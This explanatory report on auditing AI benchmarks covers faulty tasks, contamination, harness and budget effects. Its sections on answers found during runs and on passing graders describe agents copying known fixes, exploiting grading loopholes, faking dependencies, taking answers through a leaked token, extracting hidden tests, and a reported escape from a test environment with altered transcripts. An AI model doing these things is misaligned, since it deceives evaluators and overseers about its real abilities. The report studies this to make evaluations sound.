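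A system can score 80.3% even when about 30% of the tasks are broken, because some broken tasks can still be passed. The score means about 587 passes, and if 219 tasks are broken, only 512 are sound, so the system must have passed at least 75 broken tasks even if it solved every sound one. It could do that where the tests accept incomplete work, or by guessing or remembering an unstated requirement. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives this as the reason the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark.

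The system's score on the 512 sound tasks could be anywhere from 72%, if it passed all 219 broken tasks, to 100%, if it passed only 75 of them. So the published score could be too high or too low for the system's coding skill, and we can't tell which from the number of broken tasks alone.

### Checks by researchers outside OpenAI

OpenAI sells coding models, so it benefits from blaming their failures on the benchmark. It also chose the 138 tasks in its first audit based on its own model's failures. But OpenAI had helped to build SWE-bench Verified and had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, so both audits revealed its own mistakes. Other researchers have since found many faults in the same benchmarks. *PAIChecker* (2026) reports that a review of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified found 68 (13.6%) where the issue didn't match the original code change.

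Aggarwal and Hu, of Purdue University, looked only for overly strict tests. They gave each task's issue text and tests to two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and flagged the task when both models judged that some reasonable fix would fail the tests. They flagged 117 tasks (23%) in SWE-bench Verified and 258 (35%) in SWE-Bench Pro. The 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

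A low success rate could mean that the flagged tasks are harder, so Aggarwal and Hu tested their flags. They collected 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests meant to confirm the fix. Without seeing any of the patches, Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the test requirements that the issues had left open, and 61% of the patches passed the looser tests. Any loosening lets more patches through, so for comparison they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of patches passed those. Most of the patches that passed in this comparison came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches they inspected were incomplete.

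This gives a more direct estimate of the effect on strong systems. The 30 submissions failed an average of about 127 tasks, and a typical one would pass 45 more with the looser tests, so overly strict tests may explain up to about a third of their failures. At the same score, the OpenAI formula with 82 faulty tasks would have given an upper limit of 65%. Aggarwal and Hu call their gains an upper bound because some patches that pass the looser tests are probably wrong. Their work also isn't fully independent of OpenAI, because one of the two judges is an OpenAI model and some of the tasks they used to check the judges come from OpenAI's 2024 screening.

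### Automated screening

Statistics can pick out suspicious questions without anyone reading them first. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, add an upper limit *d* to the three-parameter response model:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here *d* is the chance that an extremely strong model gives the answer in the key. It should be close to 1 if the key is right and close to 0 if the key is wrong, because stronger models should choose a wrong answer less often. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0, and flag the item if the curve with *d* = 0 fits the models' answers better.

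One study used 114 models' answers to about 21,000 multiple-choice items from seven benchmarks to look for faulty items, and flagged 874. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong answer in the key. Of all 874, 81% had either a wrong answer or no single best one, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. But 3% of the unflagged items is about 550, so by this estimate the method found only a little over half of the bad items.

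GPT-5.4 decided which answer keys were wrong, so these figures depend on its judgement. The method also needs enough strong models, and it can't distinguish a wrong key from a wrong option that attracts strong models more than weak ones. A simpler check, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key, did nearly as well, and 91.5% of its top 200 flags were correct. An evaluator with a table of results could try this check in an afternoon.

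This approach is less useful for coding tasks with overly strict tests, because when every system fails a task, the results look the same whether the task is impossible or just very hard. Someone has to read the task to tell which it is, and AI agents can now do part of that work.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks a task's files for faults in the prompt, the environment and the grading, and cites evidence for each fault. It can also read records of earlier attempts at the task. Using only the files, it checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of them. The rate was 14.1% for coding benchmarks and over 40% for medical and safety benchmarks.

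Those percentages count faults the agent reported, and some of the reports are wrong. People checked 56 of the reported major faults and fully confirmed 73% of them, or 91% counting reports that were partly correct. The reports also depend on what the agent can see. On average, only 53% of the major faults it reported when it could see earlier attempts were also reported as major when it had only the files. The reports are therefore a rough guide to where reviewers should look first, but 25.7% is a poor estimate of the share of tasks that are broken.

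The table compares the methods. Each had a different set of known faults to find, so the rows don't form a ranking.

| Method | Known faults it found | Accuracy of its flags |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bikel, models' answers | a little over half (estimate) | 95% in the top 200; 81% of all 874 |
| Wang and colleagues, one agent | 14 of 21 that maintainers had fixed; 17 with partial matches | 73% of 56 major faults; 91% with partial matches |
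| Tu and colleagues, five models together | 20 of 24 that experts had corrected | not established |
| Aggarwal and Hu, two judges who must agree | 100 of 112 | 4 false flags among 94 sound tasks |

Tu and colleagues' audit of 50 tasks cost under $15, so cost is no longer a good reason to skip this step. But an auditor can flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* tested a GPT-5.4 agent on faults that benchmark authors had acknowledged, and the agent identified the right fault only 35–60% of the time. Counting any flag on a faulty task as a success overstated the detection rate by up to 54 percentage points.

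False flags become a serious problem when most tasks are sound. GPT-6.1 Sol alone found 94% of the faults in Aggarwal and Hu's test, more than the two judges together, but it also flagged 18% of the sound tasks. At those rates, on a benchmark with 50 faulty tasks and 450 sound ones, it would flag about 47 faulty tasks and 81 sound ones. The two judges together would flag about 45 faulty tasks and 19 sound ones. Even this estimate may be optimistic, because Aggarwal and Hu tested the judges only on clear cases.

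### Repairing tasks and comparing the results

Once reviewers have confirmed the faults, they can remove or repair the tasks, but repairs can introduce new faults. The *SWE-ABS* project wrote stricter tests to catch wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the project had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to the original fix. The remaining tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. Loosening tests can instead let wrong solutions pass. When Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests for one pylint task, the loosened tests accepted any absolute file path containing the tool's name, including wrong ones.

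Evaluators should rerun the same systems on a repaired benchmark, because the faults may affect their scores much more than their ranking. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line agents. Those tasks had each received an average of three hours of human review, according to the blog post *Every benchmark is broken*. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings correlated at 0.958. Rankings are less reliable among close competitors. If every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests counted as a success, 28 of the 30 leading submissions would change rank, by up to ten places.

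The payment company can therefore compare its candidates twice, once on all the tasks and once without the confirmed faulty ones. It should decide which tasks to remove before seeing which agent failed them, or it could remove the failures of an agent it already prefers. If the leading agent changes between the two comparisons, the benchmark doesn't support a choice between the candidates.

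## Check that high scores come from the skill being tested

A system can score highly on well-made tasks without having the skill the tasks are meant to test. It may have memorised the answers in training, or trained heavily on the test's format. An agent with tools may look up the answer during the test, or satisfy the grader without doing the task. Each problem needs a different check, and they don't all become common at the same level of capability.

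### Memorised answers

Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which can include published benchmarks. Even small models score higher on benchmarks they have trained on. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two copies of an open model with 7 billion parameters. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus six complete benchmarks, repeated three times. On those six benchmarks, the first copy averaged 42.5% and the second 53.3%. Frontier models memorise answers too, as OpenAI found with the fixes in SWE-bench Verified. Memorisation is therefore a risk at every level of capability, and the risk grows the longer the answers have been public.

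A developer can search its training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have the data. Even for the developer, finding no matches in newly added tasks doesn't rule out that the underlying model saw test items in earlier training.

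An outside evaluator can write new items of the same kind and see how far the score drops. The new items may simply be harder, so the evaluator also tests reference models that could not have trained on the old ones:

suspect points = tested model's drop − average drop of clean reference models

Suppose a model scores 84% on the old items and 72% on the new ones, while the reference models average 66% and 62%. The model dropped 12 points and the references dropped 4, so about 8 points are suspect. With 500 items in each test, the 95% interval for that difference is roughly 0 to 16 points if we treat the references as one model and all the scores as independent.

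The subtraction assumes that the new items test the same skill in the same format, that the references are clean, and that any extra difficulty lowers every model's score by the same number of points. The last assumption often fails when the references are much weaker than the model being tested. Under a simple response model in which all items are equally hard, an increase in difficulty that lowers one model's score from 66% to 62% would lower another's from 84% to only about 81.5%. The suspect part of the drop would then be 9.5 points instead of 8. A large excess drop also doesn't prove memorisation, since the new items might cover topics the model is bad at.

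Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried a version of this check with reworded items on models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. For models trained on the original test questions, the check found an average of 18.7 suspect points and flagged 75% of the models. It found nothing in two models trained only on legitimate practice material. The reference models were essential because rewording HellaSwag lowered even clean models' scores by about 21 points. The check missed every model trained on reworded questions, but testing with entirely new items caught them.

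Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 public models on four benchmarks, using both the original items and reworded ones. No public model moved more than three places between the two rankings, but one deliberately contaminated model fell 17 places on GSM8K. Leaked answers change the order only when some models have memorised much more than others, which was mostly not the case for these public models. All 47 are open models from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so the result may not hold for current frontier systems.

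Clean references are also hard to find for newer systems. In one set that Xiao and Cheng examined, nine of the 11 benchmarks were older than all 12 models. Some benchmark builders therefore keep part of the test private and compare scores on the private and public parts. *GIM* (2026) reports that, across 47 model configurations, the two parts gave nearly the same ability estimates, with a correlation of about 0.97.

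Keeping a test private doesn't rule out every kind of memorisation. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genetics benchmark based on published case reports. A model that has never seen the questions may still answer them by remembering the reports. A forecasting question has a similar weakness if the event happened before the model's training cutoff.

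### Training for the format

New items won't reveal that a model has trained heavily on the test's format, because they share that format. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls this "training on the test task" and doesn't regard it as cheating. A developer might add question-and-answer material to the training data because users ask questions. But developers do this to different degrees, which makes their models hard to compare.

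Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no separate training to follow instructions. When the researchers adjusted for the computing power used in training, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then trained every model on the same practice material before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. After this practice, the newer models no longer had a statistically significant lead.

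Memorising the questions could not easily explain the newer models' original lead, because the lead depended on how the researchers asked the questions. The usual method for ARC and HellaSwag compares how probable a model finds each answer's text, and newer models did no better than older ones by that method. When the researchers listed the options for the model to choose from, as MMLU does, newer models pulled ahead on the same questions. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options. The newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions, and didn't necessarily know more.

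Equal practice also changed the rankings. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K (maximum 21) and 4.8 places on MMLU (maximum 16). Some of that movement is probably noise among closely matched models. Still, it is much larger than the three places Xiao and Cheng found for leaked answers, although the two studies used different models. For someone comparing base models, unequal practice is probably a bigger concern than leaked questions.

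The problem is greatest for small base models. Older models began to beat chance on MMLU only when trained with about as much computing power as Pythia 6.9B, which has 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice examples, models trained with as little computing power as Pythia 410M also beat chance. Between those two levels, a score near chance can mean that a model hasn't learned to answer multiple-choice questions, even if it knows some of the answers.

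Evaluators can give models equal practice only if they can train the models themselves and have suitable practice material, which may be expensive or not exist. An easier check is to change the test's format and see whether the models still rank in the same order. Whether to correct for practice depends on what the scores are meant to show. A developer choosing a base model to train further should compare the candidates after equal practice, but a company buying a finished agent benefits from whatever practice the agent has had, if the company's tasks resemble the test.

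### Answers found during the run

An agent with internet access can look up an answer it hasn't memorised. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old evaluation logs for this and other kinds of cheating. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that at least 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, contained a success due to cheating. People who had competed in the challenges had posted solutions to many of them online. The only models CAISI found using those solutions to solve challenges were o3 and GPT-5, which were among the most capable in the logs.

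A more recent study found far more copying. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor, which sells a code editor with AI agents, audited 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. An AI auditor read each task and the full record of the run, without seeing whether the run had passed, and decided whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. The agent had done so in 63% of its successful runs. It usually found the fix on the public web, but in 9% of all runs the fix came from the project's history, which was still in Cursor's copy of the test environment.

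Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access, except to sites that distribute software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point.

These figures suggest that Opus 4.8 often copied fixes it could have worked out itself. It passed about 637 tasks with open access and copied the fix in 63% of them, or about 401. With access closed, it passed only about 103 fewer tasks, so it could probably have solved around three-quarters of the 401 without copying. This estimate is approximate because results vary randomly between runs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for an unnamed frontier model, which copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237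 of those tasks, or about two-thirds. Evaluators therefore need to rerun the test with access closed, because the number of copied answers alone would greatly overstate how much copying raised the score.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells its own model and promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench (Jain, 2026, *How we compare model quality in Cursor*). A finding that public benchmarks leak answers makes a benchmark built from non-public code look better. But on SWE-Bench Pro the finding hurt Cursor's own model most, and the results from Dan and colleagues, most of whom work for the benchmark's maker, Scale AI, also support it. A bigger weakness is that Jain reports no human check of the auditor's decisions. He also warns that the results depend on the prompt, since telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to cheat. Blocking the web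 may also remove legitimate help, such as documentation, along with the answers.

Cursor ran the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test of fixing bugs. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and effort setting | Open access | Closed access |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
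| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Composer 2.5 drops from second to fifth of the five models, and Opus 4.6 rises from fifth to second. Jain gives no error bars, so the order of closely matched models is uncertain, but a customer comparing Composer 2.5 with Opus 4.6 would reach opposite conclusions depending on which column they used.

Jain concludes that this behaviour is far more common in newer, more sophisticated models, but in his own results the GPT models generally showed smaller gaps and no similar growth. When Dan and colleagues ran the later Claude Opus 5 with the network open, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of runs. An agent has to be fairly capable to find a fix online, but how often it tries seems to depend heavily on its training and instructions.

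Evaluators differ in how much of an agent's access they block. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes removing the project history and blocking GitHub, and warns that more powerful models may find other ways to game the test. Cursor still allowed package sites, although CAISI had seen agents install a newer version of a library to read the fix. Dan and colleagues let the agent reach only the service that runs the model. Closing the network doesn't help if the answers are already in the environment. During the development of *SlackBench* (2026), a test of agents on collaborative projects, the researchers gave agents an access token that also opened the private repository holding the reference answers, and a few agents used it to take them.

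Evaluators can't block web access when the task is to search the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) instead sorts what a research agent finds by how much it reveals about the benchmark, from a link that names the benchmark to a page with both the question and its answer. Evaluators can look for such pages in the search logs.

### Passing the grader without doing the task

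An agent can also pass by exploiting a gap between the task and how it is graded. In one of CAISI's hacking tests, agents had to attack a server through a particular vulnerability, but the grader checked only whether the attack had the required effect. Several models produced that effect by cruder methods. Models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of the logs from this test, compared with 0.3% for Cybench.

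An easy loophole can inflate the scores of even fairly weak agents. GPT-4o was among the models that got past this grader, although CAISI never caught it finding Cybench answers online. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed the tests on five tasks with code that didn't properly fix the problem, while CAISI found no such cases for o3 or GPT-5.

Stronger agents can find less obvious shortcuts. Dan and colleagues found that when some agents couldn't download a software component they needed, they made a fake one outside the code they submitted. Their solutions passed in the environment the agent had been using but failed in a clean copy. Grading only the submitted changes in a fresh environment catches this. It can't catch a fake inside the submission, so Dan and colleagues also search the submitted code for signs of one. They also confirmed that the reference solution passes every task and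 that submitting nothing fails every task, an easy test for any benchmark maker to run.

Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran several models 475 times each on hacking tests and counted any action that was outside the task's scope or explicitly banned. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The differences between the three GPT models are small enough to be chance, so they aren't evidence that cheating rises or falls from one version to the next.

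### How cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

Once evaluators find cheating, they have to decide how to score it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some cases the model extracted information about hidden tests or the expected answer. Its estimated 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

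| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each of the three treatments depends on a questionable assumption. Counting the attempts as failures assumes the model couldn't have done those tasks honestly. Cursor's results give some reason to doubt that, since Opus 4.8 could apparently solve most of the tasks on which it had copied the fix. Leaving the attempts out assumes the remaining data are enough, but METR was left with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. Counting them as successes treats finding a loophole as software engineering skill.

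METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Counting a run that exploits a loophole as a failure is still a sensible default for a customer, who wants to know how often the agent does the work as instructed. For someone trying to rule out a dangerous capability, the same rule could make the model look weaker than it is. The evaluator should therefore publish the result under more than one scoring rule. If the decision depends on the rule, the evaluator should close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks.

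### Reading transcripts as part of scoring

A table of results doesn't show whether an agent fixed the bug or copied the fix, but the transcript usually does. Angulo and colleagues point out that a benchmark's makers can't certify in advance that an agent won't find the answers, because that depends on the model, its access and what it does during a particular run. Someone therefore has to check the transcripts for each published score.

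Reading a small sample of transcripts isn't enough when cheating is rare. If cheating occurs in 0.3% of runs, 50 randomly chosen transcripts will contain no cases 86% of the time. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes having a language model review each transcript. The model is given a list of the kinds of cheating to expect on that benchmark, examples of what does and doesn't count, and a category for anything else. People then confirmed the cases of successful cheating that CAISI reported. This method can still miss cases, so CAISI treats its rates as lower bounds.

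AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated undetected in its reported results. It expects cheating to become a bigger problem, because more capable models could find unforeseen ways to cheat or try harder to hide it. Transcripts can also be unreliable. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Investigators of that incident found that the transcripts had been altered. For agents that might tamper with transcripts, evaluators also need logs that the agent can't reach.

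Reviewers should write down their definition of cheating before they read any transcripts. AISI counts banned actions whether or not they work, while CAISI's percentages include only successful ones, so their rates aren't comparable. The definition also has to fit the claim. For example, searching for documentation is part of a programmer's normal work, so an agent shouldn't fail for it unless the task forbids it.

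The payment company can avoid much of this trouble by testing the three agents on old bugs from its private repositories, since the fixes aren't on the public web. It has to remove every later version of the code from the test copy, because those versions contain the fixes. It should then grade each patch in a clean environment and have a developer read the transcript of every passing attempt. With a few dozen tasks per agent, this would take perhaps a few days.

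## Check that low scores are not caused by the test conditions

Poor test conditions can make a system look less capable than it is. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a network that controls industrial equipment, the model got stuck on the IT sections of the network and did not finish, so AISI cautioned that the result doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems.

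A failure shows only that a system failed under that test's conditions. After a low score, an evaluator should check how the model received the test, what the prompt said, which tools and limits applied, how many attempts the system had, whether the environment worked, and whether the model refused. Elicitation is the effort to get a system's best performance.

### Access route and prompt

Evaluators usually reach a model through an API, an online service that accepts prompts and returns the model's answers. Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, and Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA, depended on which company it used. Some services cut answers short or returned nothing. One never received the setting for how hard OpenAI's gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same on low, medium and high. Epoch AI counted errors that survived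 three retries as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do in its published results, so the experiment shows how far a score can fall when nobody checks the errors.

The type of API also affects scores. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on the tau-bench benchmark differed by 23 points between its own API and the standard format that many services share. Before trusting a low score for an open-weight model, an evaluator can check whether the same service reproduces the model's known score on another benchmark.

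Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores between 74% and 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, and repeated runs of a single configuration varied by a similar amount. Prompts can matter much more for agents.

### Tools and the rest of the harness

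An agent's harness, often called a scaffold, also controls what the agent remembers between steps. Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model.

The Center for AI Safety ran three GPT-5.4 models on SWE-Bench Pro with two harnesses: Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line, and Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. The table also shows Terminus-2 scores for two Claude models and the scores the models' developers reported.

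| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points on the shared harness but trails it by 4.3 points in the developers' own figures. Using a shared harness removes one source of unfairness, but the harness can still suit one developer's models better than another's.

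In this table, the smaller GPT-5.4 models lose the most on the plain harness. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three harnesses on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. Starace predicted in advance that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but didn't find that pattern. On the harder of the two levels, the gap between the best and worst harness was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, and only 6 points for GPT-5.5.

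The 28-point gap excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault. Counting those attempts as failures cuts the gap to 14 points, because the fault mostly affected the two more elaborate harnesses. Starace's simplest harness also had different web tools from the other two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the agent plans. Chance alone would usually produce a small gap between the best and worst of three results, because that gap can't be negative.

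A popular commercial harness may not improve a model's score. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between either product and METR's default harnesses. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code did better than the default with Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did better with GPT-5 in only 14.5%.

Epoch AI advises using a standard harness to compare models and a leading product to find out what the best systems can do. The standard harness may be more reliable for ranking a wide range of models than for separating models of similar ability. Ndzomga (2026), cited by Starace, compared 33 harnesses and found that model rankings stayed stable even though scores were hard to predict.

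### When the harness changes

When an evaluator improves a harness, new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in version 2.0.0. It then re-tested key models, and their scores rose significantly. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the default chart now shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards. If the chart had kept the older scores, readers could have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for progress in the models.

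Epoch AI has since made smaller changes, such as tidying how it provides tools, but it didn't expect these to affect existing scores, so it didn't restart the chart. Because the February upgrade changed several things at once, we can't tell from the rise in scores which of the old conditions had been holding the models back.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The largest recent harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that a system must work out without instructions. Its scores compare the number of actions a system takes with the number people need. The benchmark's maker published two headline scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the day the model launched, 62.7% and 99.9%.

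ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how its two test setups differ. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its models. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

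| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap between the harnesses is nearly as large when both run at maximum effort. At low effort, the gap is 80 points. An evaluator who ran only the Standard harness at low effort might have concluded that Astra could barely play.

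OpenAI had already investigated this problem in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from this explanation, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support it, at least for OpenAI's models.

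Astra's 62.7% score can be used to compare it with other models under the same minimal conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under those conditions, so the improvement is large. Astra's 99.9% score supports the claim that it can play these games almost perfectly with its developer's memory features. That score matters more to someone who will use Astra with those features.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this. The 99.9% also doesn't show that Astra is better at these games than every rival. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

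### Token and time limits

Most evaluations stop an agent after a set number of tokens, turns or hours. Long tasks tend to need more tokens, so these limits cut them off first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

A tight token limit can therefore also lower estimates of models' time horizons and of how fast those horizons are growing. When AISI raised the limit on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' 80% time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

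*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), part of the same AISI research, compares usual budgets with much larger ones on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. It covers six models, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4. The last column of the table shows the average gain for each tenfold increase in budget, which is the total gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew.

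| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Tested budget | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1M tokens | 10M | 11.7 points | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

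McFadyen and colleagues describe both coding benchmarks as having little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. That description fits the SWE-Bench Pro results, but the gain on Terminal-Bench was small mainly because the budget grew by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

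A tight token limit can still be useful. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for one of its time-horizon measures, although it says this understates what models can do. Without the limit, the newest models solve so many of the tasks that their horizons can't be calculated. Researchers can use the capped results to compare models, but not to establish the longest task a model can do.

### Number of attempts

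A low score from one run may be partly due to bad luck. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they chose.

Averaging several runs doesn't make the test easier, but counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds does. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

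P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A system with a 20% chance of success per attempt has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The second figure is the right measure if someone can recognise the successful attempt, for instance by running a reliable test. A customer who receives ten patches and can't tell which one works is not much better off than one who receives a single patch.

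McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in each run and counted the run as a success if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra budget raised scores by 15.5 points when models got feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 8.3 points when they didn't. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Their curves therefore show the success rate a model can reach with repeated tries, which may be well above what a user would get from its final answer.

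### Environment faults and refusals

Agents also fail because the computer they are working on fails. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allowances of memory and processing power. Under the strictest setting, the system shut down any task that exceeded its allowance, even briefly, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With no limit, the error rate fell to 0.5% and the score was 6 points higher.

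Only part of that gain came from removing faults. Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources cut errors to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, agents could use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a minimum amount of resources and setting a higher limit, close enough to the minimum that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise.

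Terminal-Bench 4.0 used this method and gave every task an eight-hour time limit. The strongest models now rarely run out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did, or exceeded its output limit. Its run used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers hadn't switched on a setting that allows longer outputs, so Sonnet 5 may be capable of a higher score.

Most of the remaining errors are refusals and outputs that exceed the limit. The maintainers removed two tasks because of refusals. A refusal is weak evidence of whether the model could have done the task, so an evaluator measuring ability should count refusals separately. But a customer whose own work would trigger the same refusals should count them as failures.

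### A procedure for elicitation

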